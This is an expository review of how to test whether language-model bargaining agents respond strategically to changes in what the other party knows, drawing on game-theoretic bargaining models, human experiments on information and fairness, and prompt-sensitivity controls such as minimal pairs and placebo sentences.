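# Whether language models respond strategically to changes in what other parties know

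## What it means to respond to another party's knowledge

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A game consists of players, the actions each can take, what each knows, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. Haggling over a price, bidding in an auction, and playing a hand of poker are all games in this sense. In many games, a player's best move depends on what the other players know. In poker, for example, a bluff works only against someone who can't see the bluffer's cards.

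Large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to continue the text they are given, have begun to play such games on people's behalf. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long marketplace in which copies of the company's model Claude traded the belongings of 69 employees. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell, what they hoped to get for it and what they would pay for other things. The answers went into a prompt, the written instructions for that employee's agent. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals, and no human stepped in until the employees met to swap the goods. It is hard to establish whether such an agent changes its conduct when the other side's knowledge changes, and whether it does so for strategic reasons.

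### A bag of rice

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) uses the sale of one kilogram of white rice to illustrate bargaining. The buyer can get the same rice on the open market for $2.00, so they have no reason to pay more. The seller can sell to the market for $1.00 and has no reason to take less. The most a buyer will pay and the least a seller will accept are called their reservation prices.

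If the two trade at a price *p*, the buyer's payoff is 2.00 − *p* and the seller's is *p* − 1.00. If they fail to agree, both get nothing beyond what the market offers anyway. The two payoffs always add up to the same amount:

(2.00 − *p*) + (*p* − 1.00) = 1.00

That dollar is the surplus, the gain from the deal. The price only determines how the buyer and seller split it. At $1.50, each gets 50 cents; at $1.20, the buyer gets 80 cents and the seller gets 20 cents.

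In bargaining, a reservation price, the worst price a buyer or seller would accept, is usually private information that the other side lacks. *Used Car Salesbots?* draws its reservation prices so that a deal is always possible. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) sets a harder problem, in which neither side knows whether the buyer's limit is above the seller's, and the two have to find out by talking whether a deal is possible.

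An information asymmetry exists when one party knows something relevant to the outcome that another does not. Suppose the seller knows that the buyer will pay up to $2.00, but the buyer does not know that the seller will accept as little as $1.00. The seller, the informed side, can ask for $1.90, knowing that the buyer still gains by accepting. The buyer, the uninformed side, cannot tell whether $1.90 is close to the seller's minimum or far above it. Knowledge also comes in degrees. A party may know the other's exact limit, a range that contains it, or only that some profitable price exists. An information condition is one experimental setting of who knows what, with the rest of the game held fixed.

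### Three changes in knowledge

When a language model plays the buyer in an experiment, the experimenter can make three kinds of change to what somebody knows. Studies often fail to distinguish them.

A model acting as the buyer may learn that the seller's floor is $1.00. A sensible buyer would then lower its offers, but it would be responding to a change in its own knowledge, since the seller knows only what it knew before. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) studies changes of this sort. Its agents negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, and the buyer, the seller, both or neither receive a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. The experiment tests whether a model can use information to its advantage, but not whether it takes account of what the other side has learned.

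Alternatively, the seller may learn that the buyer would pay $2.00. The rice, the market and the buyer's limit are all unchanged, but the claim "I can't go above $1.30", which might have worked on a seller who didn't know the limit, will no longer work. A buyer that understands this will drop the claim and argue something else, perhaps that the seller also loses if the deal falls through. The other side can also learn something about the world both act in. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms hold food, worth two points to an agent who is alone there, one point each to a pair and nothing to a larger group. An agent who chooses the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. Only one agent knows which room that is. If the other three found out, the rooms and points would stay the same, but the informed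 agent could no longer gain by keeping quiet.

The remaining possibility is that someone learns what another party knows, which game theorists call second-order knowledge. If the seller has known about the $2.00 from the start and the buyer only now discovers this, nobody has learned anything new about prices, but the buyer has the same reason as before to give up its bluff. In one variation of *Four Bridges*, all four agents receive a statement that one of them knows the death room, but the statement doesn't name that agent. The three uninformed agents still don't know which room to avoid, but they have reason to ask why nobody has warned them. The informed agent receives the same statement, so it can work out that they might ask.

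The seller may also know that the buyer knows that the seller knows a fact. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) designed an experiment with human bargainers to separate the effect of who holds a piece of information from the effect of its being common knowledge.

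Game theory also provides a reason to separate "I learn something" from "others learn that I know it". Game theorists had long remarked that a better-informed player can end up with a lower payoff. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected that this remark compares two different games. He showed that if only one player's information improves, that player cannot be worse off in equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. For example, a buyer who secretly learns the lowest price a seller will accept can always ignore that knowledge. The buyer can be harmed only if the seller finds out and bargains differently.

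Only two of these changes bear on whether a model responds to another party's knowledge: the other side learns something, or someone learns what another party knows. Even then, the model has to find out about the change. If the experimenter tells the seller the buyer's limit but leaves the buyer's prompt alone, the buyer model starts from the same text as before, and its opening offer can differ only by chance. Its later offers may well differ because the seller now bargains harder, but that is a reaction to the seller's offers. The model might infer that the seller may have learned its limit if, for example, the seller turns down everything under $1.95. But an experimenter who relies on such inference cannot easily tell a model that failed to infer the change from one that inferred it and did not act on it.

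The four information conditions of Miceli-Barone and colleagues show that single sentences in a prompt can matter a lot. Every prompt includes the agent's own reservation price. The table lists what else each prompt includes about prices and knowledge.

| Condition | In the seller's prompt | In the buyer's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The buyer's price | The seller's price |
| Buyer unaware | The buyer's price; a statement that the buyer has only a range for the seller's price | A range for the seller's price |
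| Seller unaware | A range for the buyer's price | The seller's price; a statement that the seller has only a range for the buyer's price |
| Both unaware | A range for the buyer's price; a statement that the buyer has only a range for the seller's price | A range for the seller's price; a statement that the seller has only a range for the buyer's price |

In the full condition, both agents know both prices, but neither agent is told in its prompt that the other side knows its price. Similarly, between "both unaware" and "buyer unaware", the seller goes from knowing a range to knowing the exact figure. This is a large change in the seller's knowledge, but the buyer's prompt only loses a sentence and includes nothing about what the seller has learned.

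Comparing the seller's prompts in the "full" and "buyer unaware" conditions comes closer to a real test. Both prompts give the seller the buyer's exact price, and the second adds a statement of what information the buyer lacks. But the buyer's prompt also changes between these conditions, so the final price reflects both parties' responses. The seller's opening offer is better evidence because the seller makes it before seeing anything from the buyer.

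### Strategic responses and prompt sensitivity

An agent responds strategically when it changes its conduct based on how it expects the other party to act, and the change serves the agent's own stated goal. Suppose the buyer learns that the seller knows the buyer's limit, and immediately offers $2.00. The buyer may have predicted that the seller will now hold out for everything, but the offer isn't strategic because it gives away the whole dollar of surplus. Cosentino and colleagues make the same distinction between modelling the other side and using that model to one's own advantage. A buyer whose price improves for reasons unconnected with what it expects of the seller isn't responding strategically either.

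The goal has to be stated because behavior alone does not show whether a move was good. An even split is a poor result for a buyer instructed to pay as little as possible, but a good one for a buyer instructed to be fair. One participant in *Project Deal* wanted his coworkers to think of him as nice and not as a haggler, so conceding on price may have been the right move for his agent.

Prompt sensitivity is a change in behavior caused by changes in wording, order or labels when the game itself stays the same. For example, one could write "two dollars" instead of "$2.00", call the buyer "Agent A", or swap two sentences of the instructions. These changes are payoff-irrelevant, meaning that they don't alter the available actions, the payoffs or any relevant knowledge. A player who cared only about the game would bargain as before.

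Neither definition requires a model to have a mind. Miceli-Barone and colleagues caution that words such as "lying" and "believing" are metaphors when applied to their agents, and the same caution applies to "knowing" and "expecting". For a language model, knowing the seller's price means having it in the text or being able to work it out from the text. An experiment can establish whether the model's output varies with another party's knowledge as a good bargainer's conduct would.

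### Every change of knowledge is a change of text

An experimenter who works with people can hand the seller a note in another room. A language model receives only text, so the experimenter has to change that text to change what the buyer model treats the seller as knowing. Every information condition is therefore also a different prompt.

Adding the sentence "The seller knows that you would pay up to $2.00" to the buyer's instructions tells the model what the seller knows, but it also changes the prompt in other ways. It repeats the figure $2.00, which would raise the bid of a model whose offers drift towards numbers in its prompt. It also makes the prompt longer and the scene slightly adversarial. If the buyer's opening offer then rises from $1.20 to $1.50, the seller's knowledge or any of these other changes could be the cause. Opposite effects can also cancel out, leaving the average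 price unchanged even though the model responded to the seller's knowledge.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) draw on causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. They argue that every edit to a prompt is a compound treatment, because it changes both the variable of interest and the words that express it. A prompt can state in dozens of ways that the seller knows the buyer's limit, and "the effect of the seller's knowledge" is a single quantity only if all of them would produce the same outcome. Statisticians call this assumption treatment variation irrelevance. In the paper's medical example, a model changes its diagnosis when someone edits the patient's gender. That alone does not show that the model is sensitive to gender, because a paraphrase with the same meaning might have changed the diagnosis just as often.

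A change in one stated fact can shift what a model assumes about facts the prompt leaves out, so careful wording would not remove the whole difficulty. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, trace this to a difference between human and simulated subjects. People and the shops they visit exist before the experiment and stay the same when the experimenter changes a price, whereas the prompt creates a simulated subject's setting. In ordinary market data, a high price for one product tends to go with high prices for its competitors, so a model given a higher price has grounds to assume that competing products also cost more, even though the experimenter meant to change only one price. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes the related argument that models treat an experimental prompt as a request for a plausible scenario and rebuild the scenario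 around whatever has changed.

The rice seller example raises the same problem, because a stranger would need some way of knowing what this buyer is willing to pay. The two may have traded before, the market may post its prices, or the seller may have been in the business for thirty years. Each explanation suggests a different opponent, and a model may assume one without stating it. Gui and Toubia were concerned with models that stand in for human consumers, and an agent with a stated limit and payoff has less to fill in. Still, most bargaining prompts leave open how the other side got its knowledge. Experimenters can't solve this just by adding every missing detail, since both works warn that a detail carries more weight in a prompt than it would in life. The remedies therefore include comparing prompts as well as making them fuller.

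### What the other party knows, and who it is

An experimenter can also keep everyone's knowledge of the game fixed and change the opponent. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a three-player guessing game against fellow students and against ChatGPT and Claude. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The rules stayed the same, but how far the students expected their opponents to reason changed with the type of opponent. The same design can be used to test models, since a prompt can describe the rice seller as a human, a program, a novice or a trader.

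A model that adjusts to a description of its opponent's skill or temperament may be reasoning strategically, but it can expect a great deal or very little of an opponent without supposing that the opponent has learned anyone's limit. In practice, though, describing the seller as "an experienced rice trader" also suggests that the seller can guess what buyers will pay, and "the seller knows your limit" suggests that the seller is experienced. A test of responses to knowledge has to keep the description of the opponent constant, and even then, saying that the seller knows the limit still suggests experience.

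### What depends on the answer

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a buyer who hopes to pay $500 for a product but would pay up to $1,000 if necessary. The buyer's agent needs both figures to decide when to walk away. If the seller's agent learns the $1,000 limit, it can tell how far to raise the price without losing the sale. Whoever runs a market for such agents therefore has to decide what to disclose, to whom and how precisely. Erdogan and colleagues call this choice an information policy.

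Sharing information is sometimes better than keeping it secret. It can help one agent capture more of the gain from a trade, but it can also help two agents find a trade that benefits both. If they are trading a single bag of rice, they have little to discover beyond whether a deal is possible, but they can have much more to discover when several goods or contract terms are involved.

This matters to people who delegate bargaining because private information can leak. Suppose the buyer's agent learns that the seller's agent has seen the buyer's $1,000 budget. An agent that responds strategically stops claiming a $500 budget and turns to any real alternatives its user has, while one that doesn't respond keeps making a claim the other side knows is false. If the agent reacts mainly to wording, its user's price depends on how messages are phrased, and the other side writes half of them.

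## What theory and human experiments predict when knowledge changes

The rice buyer will pay up to $2.00 and the seller will accept as little as $1.00. Game theory predicts different prices depending on who may make an offer, how often, and whether the other side sees it before replying. These rules also determine whether a change in what one side knows should change how the other side behaves, so an experimenter can score a model only against the prediction for a particular game.

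### When both sides know both prices

Nash (1950) asked what deal two reasonable people would reach, given only what each stands to gain. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) sets out the four conditions he placed on the answer. No other deal may be better for both players. Players in identical positions get identical payoffs. Removing deals that the players would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome. Rescaling one player's payoffs, such as by counting in cents instead of dollars, doesn't change which deal they strike. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to pick the deal that maximizes the product of the two players' gains. For the rice, that product is (2.00 − *p*)(*p* − 1.00), which is largest at *p* = 1.50, an even split.

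Rubinstein (1982) modeled the haggling itself. Players take turns making offers, and each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by a factor δ below 1. Let *x* be the share that the player making an offer keeps. The other player could refuse, make the next offer and keep *x* then, which is worth δ*x* now. The proposer must therefore give away δ*x*, so *x* = 1 − δ*x*, or *x* = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9 the proposer keeps about 53 cents of the dollar, and as δ approaches 1 the split approaches Nash's. If one player is more patient, that player gets more.

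If the rules allow only a single offer, the price no longer splits the gain evenly. In this game, called the ultimatum game, the responder can only accept or reject the offer, and a responder who cares only about money accepts any gain, however small. A seller who knows the buyer's limit therefore asks for $1.99 and gets it. If the buyer makes the offer instead, the price is $1.01. Changing who makes the offer shifts the price by 98 cents, even though the rice and what each side knows stay the same.

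Now suppose the buyer and seller write down prices at the same time, and trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. If both write $1.30, the buyer would lose the deal by bidding less and pay more by bidding more, while the seller would lose the deal by asking for more and earn less by asking for less. Neither gains by changing their number, so $1.30 is an equilibrium, and by the same argument so is every price between $1.00 and $2.00. Failing to trade can also be an equilibrium. If the seller asks for $3.00 and the buyer bids 50 cents, neither can reach a profitable deal by changing only their own number. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, a set of lecture slides, concludes that bargaining is at heart a problem of coordinating expectations, even when everyone has full information. Under these rules theory predicts almost nothing about the price, so a pair of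 models that settles on $1.10 and a pair that settles on $1.90 are both playing an equilibrium.

### When reservation prices are private

Suppose the seller makes the only offer and knows just that the buyer's limit is between $1.00 and $2.50, with every value equally likely. An ask of *p* earns *p* − 1.00 with probability (2.50 − *p*)/1.50. The expected gain is largest at *p* = 1.75, where the buyer accepts half the time and the seller earns 37.5 cents on average. A seller who knew the limit would ask for exactly that amount and earn 75 cents on average. If the buyer's limit is $2.00, a seller who learns it raises the price from $1.75 to $2.00, and the buyer loses a gain of 25 cents.

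In both cases, the buyer should still accept any price below $2.00. If the buyer makes the only offer, the seller's discovery changes nothing for players who care only about money, because the seller accepts any price above $1.00 regardless of the buyer's limit. A model that ignores a change in the other side's knowledge may therefore be playing perfectly. To test for a strategic response, an experimenter needs rules under which the change alters what the model should do. Several rounds of offers would work, because a buyer can then refuse an offer to suggest a low limit, which fails if the seller knows the limit.

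Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied simultaneous sealed offers when each side knows only its own reservation price. In the standard example the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If bid and ask overlap, the two trade at the midpoint. One equilibrium is

buyer's bid = 2*v*/3 + 1/12

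seller's ask = 2*c*/3 + 1/4

To see where the bid comes from, take the seller's rule as given. Asks then spread evenly upwards from 1/4. A buyer who bids *b* trades whenever the ask is below *b*, which happens with a probability proportional to *b* − 1/4. The average ask in those cases lies halfway between 1/4 and *b*, so the average price is (3*b* + 1/4)/4. The buyer therefore chooses *b* to maximize

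(*v* − (3*b* + 1/4)/4) × (*b* − 1/4)

A higher bid makes a trade more likely but also more expensive, and the two effects balance at *b* = 2*v*/3 + 1/12. The same calculation from the seller's side gives the ask. The 1/12 is a third of the lowest ask the buyer expects, so the formula determines how much more a buyer should bid when they have reason to expect higher asks.

Subtracting one formula from the other shows that the two trade only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. With *v* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.4, the bid is about 0.62, the ask is about 0.52, and they trade at 0.57. With *v* = 0.6 and the same cost, the bid is about 0.48, which is below the ask, so they don't trade, although a trade would have created a surplus of 0.2. Overall, they complete 9/16 of the profitable trades, but the ones they miss have the smallest gains, so they still capture 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%.

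Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no bargaining rules can guarantee a trade whenever one is worthwhile if they must also give both sides reason to reveal their prices honestly, leave neither side expecting to lose by taking part, and work without an outside subsidy. The theorem assumes that the two prices are independent and that their ranges overlap, so that sometimes no deal is worth making. It therefore doesn't apply to Miceli-Barone and colleagues' rice experiment, where prices are drawn so that a deal is always possible.

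The linear formulas describe only one of many equilibria, so experiments are needed to show whether people follow them. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight experiments in which people captured a large part of the gains and behaved roughly as the linear equilibrium predicts. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) found that individual players' bids and asks over 50 rounds agreed well with the Chatterjee–Samuelson solution.

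All these calculations need a stated range for the unknown price, which a prompt with no information about the other side lacks. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* that such a setting isn't a well-defined game. They compared their models with an equilibrium price only where both agents knew both reservation prices.

### When knowing more does harm

More information cannot hurt someone who decides alone and can always ignore it, a point that Erdogan and colleagues attribute to Blackwell (1953). It can hurt a bargainer, because the opponent may adapt. In the earlier sealed-price example with full information, the buyer and seller both write $1.50. If both know that the buyer will read the seller's ask before bidding, the seller writes $1.99 instead, and the buyer matches it because refusing would gain nothing. The buyer's gain falls from 50 cents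 to one cent. If the buyer had read the ask in secret, the seller would still have written $1.50 and the buyer would have lost nothing, as Neyman's result requires.

Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that ignorance can strengthen a bargainer. A person who cannot receive a threat has no reason to give in to it. A buyer who leaves an offer of $1.10 and then switches off their phone forces the seller to choose between $1.10 and no sale. In both cases, the ignorance only works if the other side knows about it. An agent may therefore be bargaining well when it declines to learn something and makes sure the other side knows.

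### What a free message can convey

Bargainers can also send messages, which economists call cheap talk if the messages do not themselves change anyone's payoffs. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled an informed sender who sends such a message to an uninformed receiver, whose action then affects them both. They showed that the message can reveal everything the sender knows only if the two want the same thing, and that the most it can reveal shrinks as their interests diverge.

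In their leading example, the sender knows a number *m*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to *m*, while the sender wants *m* + *b*. If *b* = 0.1, exact reports can't last, because a receiver who believed them would give the sender a reason to overstate every number by 0.1. But the sender can still send a vaguer message that the receiver believes, saying "low" when *m* is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The receiver then responds with the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender with *m* = 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so senders below that point prefer to say "low" and senders above it prefer to say "high". When *b* is 0.25 or more, no message conveys any information. For any *b*, there is also an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores the sender, who then has no reason to say anything informative.

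The rice seller is in a worse position than this sender, because the seller always wants the buyer to think the cost is higher than it is. Saying "I paid $1.80 for this bag" should not persuade a buyer who understands this incentive. A buyer who has seen the invoice will recognize a false claim and reject it.

### Dividing lottery tickets

Experiments with people give different benchmarks, some of which contradict the theory. Roth and Malouf describe an early case by Nydegger and Owen (1975), in which ten pairs of students sat together and divided 60 chips, worth one cent each to one student and two cents each to the other. Nash's solution gives each student 30 chips. All ten pairs gave 40 chips to the first student and 20 to the second, so each received 40 cents.

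That result could be due to the assumption that people value every cent equally. Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, removed the assumption by having players divide lottery tickets. Each player's percentage of the tickets was their chance of winning their own cash prize. Whatever their attitudes to money or risk, players prefer more tickets because they give a better chance of winning. The size of a prize only rescales its owner's payoffs, so Nash's solution predicts a 50–50 division of the tickets whatever the prizes are and whoever knows about them.

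In one of the games, the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. A 50–50 division would give the players equal chances of winning, while 75–25 in favor of the player with the smaller prize would give them equal expected winnings. When players knew only their own prize, the eight pairs stayed close to equal chances, with the smaller-prize player 2.5 percentage points behind on average. When both players knew both prizes, the smaller-prize player came out 34.6 points ahead on average across eleven pairs, a division of roughly 67–33. Results also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 19 points, compared with under 5 when players knew only their own prize. Knowing both prizes should have been irrelevant, but it moved the average division most of the way from one fairness norm, equal chances, to another, equal expected winnings.

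Crawford describes a follow-up in which the prizes came in chips that players could later exchange for money in private. Some players knew the other's prize in chips but not what the chips were worth. This game has the same structure as one where both players know the money prizes, with chips in place of dollars, yet these players agreed on close to 50–50. Human bargainers also react to labels that leave the game unchanged, so a model that does so is not necessarily departing from human behavior.

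Roth and Murnighan then varied who was informed. One player had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize, and each always knew their own. There were four cases: neither player knew the other's prize, only the $20 player did, only the $5 player did, or both did. They ran each case with two sets of instructions, making eight conditions. One set made it common knowledge who was informed, while the other told players only that the other player might or might not know their prize.

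*Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides on these experiments, uses a puzzle to show why we might expect this last difference to matter. Two people wear red hats, and each sees only the other's. A bell rings every minute, and anyone who knows that their own hat is red must leave at the next ring. Nobody ever leaves. Then someone announces that at least one hat is red, which both already knew. Neither leaves at the next bell. Each then reasons that the other would have left on seeing a blue hat, so their own hat must be red, and both leave at the following bell. Each learned from the announcement that the other also knew at least one hat was red.

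In the experiment, how players split the tickets depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. The split clustered around 50–50 unless they did, in which case it moved more than halfway towards giving them 80%, the share that would have equalised expected winnings. Players could tell each other their prizes, but when only the $20 player knew both, that player usually kept quiet. Many of the $5 players wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, but most still settled for half. Crawford takes this as evidence that people weren't simply trying to be fair, since the informed side used the other's ignorance to choose which standard of fairness would apply.

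Common knowledge mattered more for whether the players agreed at all. The slides give these rates of disagreement:

| Who knew both prizes | Common knowledge who was informed | Not common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Where the $5 player knew both prizes, disagreement was more frequent without common knowledge. A plausible reason is that the $20 player couldn't tell whether someone demanding 70% of the tickets had compared the prizes or was merely greedy. In the other two rows, disagreement was slightly less frequent without common knowledge. Nash's solution predicts no disagreement in any cell, though equilibria in which players randomize between demands allow for some. Of these human results, the comparison between the two columns comes closest to a test of second-order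 knowledge, because each player's knowledge of the prizes is the same across a row.

### Ultimatum games with a hidden sum

In the lottery experiments, players could talk and make as many proposals as they liked. Ultimatum games allow only one offer and one reply, which makes it easier to see who is responding to what. *Experimental Results on Ultimatum Games with Incomplete Information* (Mitzkewitz and Nagel, 1993) compared two versions in which only the proposer knew the sum. In the offer game the proposer names what the responder will get, while in the demand game the proposer names what they will keep, so the responder must guess what is left. Theory predicts nearly the same result for both, but people behaved significantly differently in the two games. The players wrote complete strategies in advance and, according to the working-paper version, *Envy, Greed, and Anticipation in Ultimatum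 Games with Incomplete Information*, played eight periods against changing anonymous opponents.

Informed proposers can also use the other side's ignorance to make a low offer look fair. In *Two-level ultimatum bargaining with incomplete information* (Güth, Huck and Ockenfels, 1996), one player offered an amount to two others, who would then divide it between them. Only the first player knew whether the total was large or small. When it was large, most first players offered two thirds of the small total, which would have been the other two players' fair share if the total had been small.

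The most complete human benchmark is the two-by-two experiment in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* (Huang, Kessler and Niederle, 2023). The buyer's value was 70 or 90 units and the seller's cost was 10 or 30, each equally likely. The buyer made one offer, which the seller accepted or refused. All 374 participants knew their own figure and learned from instructions read aloud who else knew it. They played 30 rounds with randomly chosen partners.

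For players who care only about money, the prediction takes a few lines of arithmetic. A buyer who knows the cost offers that cost and keeps the whole surplus. A buyer with a value of 70 who doesn't know the cost can offer 30 and gain 40 for certain, or offer 10 and gain 60 half the time, which is worth 30. The buyer should therefore offer 30, and the same holds at a value of 90. Learning the cost should save the buyer 10 units on average. The seller's learning the buyer's value should change nothing. The average shares of the surplus in the last ten rounds were quite different:

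| Who knew both value and cost | Buyer's share | Seller's share | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.2% | 39.0% | 11.8% |
| Only the seller | 53.8% | 35.1% | 11.1% |
| Only the buyer | 54.9% | 34.5% | 10.6% |
| Neither | 54.2% | 31.9% | 13.9% |

Sellers earned more when they knew the buyer's value, whether or not the buyer knew their cost. Much of this gain came from the buyers' offers. Buyers with a value of 90 offered less when the seller couldn't see that value, by 6.8 units if they knew the seller's cost and 4.5 units if they didn't. High-value buyers were passing themselves off as low-value ones. Huang and colleagues also paid buyers to predict accurately which offers sellers would accept, and buyers expected uninformed sellers to accept lower offers. This is good evidence of a strategic response, because buyers' offers and expectations both changed with what the seller knew,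 while their own information about prices stayed the same in each comparison.

The sellers' behavior is harder to classify. When neither player knew the other's figure, sellers with a cost of 30 were 14.2 percentage points more likely to accept a given offer than when the buyer had known the cost. They stood to earn the same amount in both cases, and only the buyer's knowledge differed. Kagel, Kim and Moser (1996), in *Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs*, had found something similar using chips worth three times as much to one player as to the other. People refused unequal offers more often when the proposer had made them unequal on purpose. People who refuse for this reason are responding to another party's knowledge, but they lose money by doing so. A model told to maximize its earnings would match the human benchmark if it imitated them, but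 it would fail the theoretical one.

Buyers gained nothing from learning the seller's cost. If the seller was already informed, learning the cost reduced the buyer's share from 53.8% to 49.2%. Huang and colleagues conclude that when everyone can see who is informed, sellers have a reason to seek information and buyers have a reason to avoid it.

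## Telling a strategic response from sensitivity to wording

Human buyers in Huang and colleagues' experiment offered less when the seller could not see how much they valued the goods. If a language model did the same, it might be responding to the different wording of its prompt rather than to what the seller knows. To separate the two, an experimenter needs controls that measure how much the model's offers change when the wording changes but the game stays the same.

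### How far wording alone can move a model

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had language models play a two-player bluffing game. Each player privately draws a number from 1 to 6 and announces a number at least as high as the one drawn. Each also picks a threshold in advance and challenges the other player's announcement if it reaches that threshold. The player with the higher announcement earns 3 points. If a player challenges a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If the challenged announcement was honest, the challenger loses 2 points and the honest player gains 2.

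In the computed equilibrium, players bluff whenever they draw a 1 or a 2 and are otherwise honest. One announcement in three is a bluff, so the average payoff from a challenge is 4 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0, and players have no reason to challenge more or less often. When they draw a 1, 2 or 3, players bluff two thirds of the time.

To test the effect of wording, they described this game in three ways: as a narrative about claims and challenges, as a formal academic mechanism, and as a bare list of payoffs. Each model played ten games against a copy of itself under each description, for 60 games in all. The table shows how often the model bluffed when it drew a 1, 2 or 3.

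| Description of the game | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | 7.9% | 58.8% |
| Formal | 67.4% | 58.9% |
| Payoffs only | 65.0% | 57.7% |

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, hardly ever bluffed when given the narrative, but bluffed at close to the equilibrium rate with either of the other descriptions, so testing it with the narrative alone would be misleading. Claude Haiku's rate barely changed across the descriptions, but that doesn't show that its play is strategic, since a fixed habit of bluffing 59% of the time would produce the same result. In the larger study, which covered seven models, a constant bluffing rate fitted to each model predicted its later choices at least as well as any of the equilibrium theories tested.

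The first release of the paper had reported the opposite result, that rewording the game ended bluffing. It gave a bluffing rate of exactly zero for both models under both rewordings. The zeros came from the analysis code, which looked for each game's history in a part of the log that the reworded prompts left empty. When it found no observations, it returned 0 instead of marking the value as missing. Pechon-Elkins and Chun corrected the claim after returning to the raw transcripts.

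They also warn that the narrative style itself may not have caused the new result. Only the narrative used the word "bluff" and gave a worked example of one. The other two descriptions showed the range of legal announcements again every round, which made opportunities to bluff easier to see. Ten games per cell are enough to show the direction of a change this large, but they don't isolate its cause.

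Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) tried many more wordings in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*. They use *x* for the part of a prompt that affects the payoffs and *z* for the rest. If each *x* has a single best response, a model that always gives that response cannot react to *z*. They wrote 40 versions of each of seven economic games, changing only *z* between versions, and varied the sums of money within each version.

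They then fitted a simple regression that predicts the model's action from *x*, once on a group of versions and once on a held-back version, and compared how the two regressions did on the held-back version. They measured the difference with total variation distance, which is 0 if the two regressions give the same joint distribution of predicted and actual actions, and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. The distance averaged 0.349 across four models (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B and two sizes of Llama 3.1). This means that for any 0-to-1 score of how well the regression describes the model, moving to a new wording can change the average score by up to 0.349.

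The distance depended heavily on the game. It was 0.052 for choices between lotteries and about 0.20 for number guessing and games given as payoff tables. It was 0.464 for contributing to a common pool, 0.480 for the ultimatum game, and 0.525 for both the dictator game, where one player decides what to give, and a game about trusting a partner with money. Price bargaining most resembles the ultimatum game, so it is probably one of the sensitive cases.

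These figures are upper bounds, so they don't mean that behavior shifted by 35% or 48%. By a more modest measure, adding a variable for which wording was used to the regression explained an extra 7.6 percentage points of the variation in choices when the models answered directly, and 3.4 points when they reasoned step by step first. Reasoning reduced the average distance from 0.373 to 0.326, but increased it by 21% in the ultimatum game. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, was among the most stable in the three games where Dong and colleagues ran it, none of which involved dividing money with someone. All of these models are small or older, so the numbers can't be carried over to the strongest current ones.

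*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It estimates that describing a social dilemma as sharing between friends instead of as business raises cooperation by 31 percentage points, but it reconstructed that figure from published rates and ran no new games.

### Writing the prompts

Suppose the model under test is the rice buyer, with a limit of $2.00. One prompt includes the sentence "The rice seller knows your $2.00 limit," and the other replaces it with "The rice seller does not know your $2.00 limit." Prompts that differ in only one statement are called a minimal pair. Nothing else differs between them, so the model can't be reacting to some other fact that changed along with the seller's knowledge. Stating the seller's ignorance is better than leaving the sentence out, because a model told nothing about the seller's knowledge may assume either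 that the seller knows the limit or that the seller doesn't.

The pair still differs in tone, so an experimenter can add a placebo sentence, such as "Your older sister knows your $2.00 limit." It has as many words as the sentence about the informed seller and repeats the same figure, but the sister has no part in the sale. If offers rise just as much after this sentence, the repeated figure, the extra words or the idea that someone knows the limit is enough to raise them.

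In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), Lorè, Zhu and Heydari used placebos to study messages between agents. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters played ten-round games with two options. In half of the games, the agents exchanged one-sentence messages before each choice. Agents switched options from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. The researchers then replaced the partner's latest message in recorded games with trivia such as "The sky is blue" and calculated how likely the model's successive choices were to differ.

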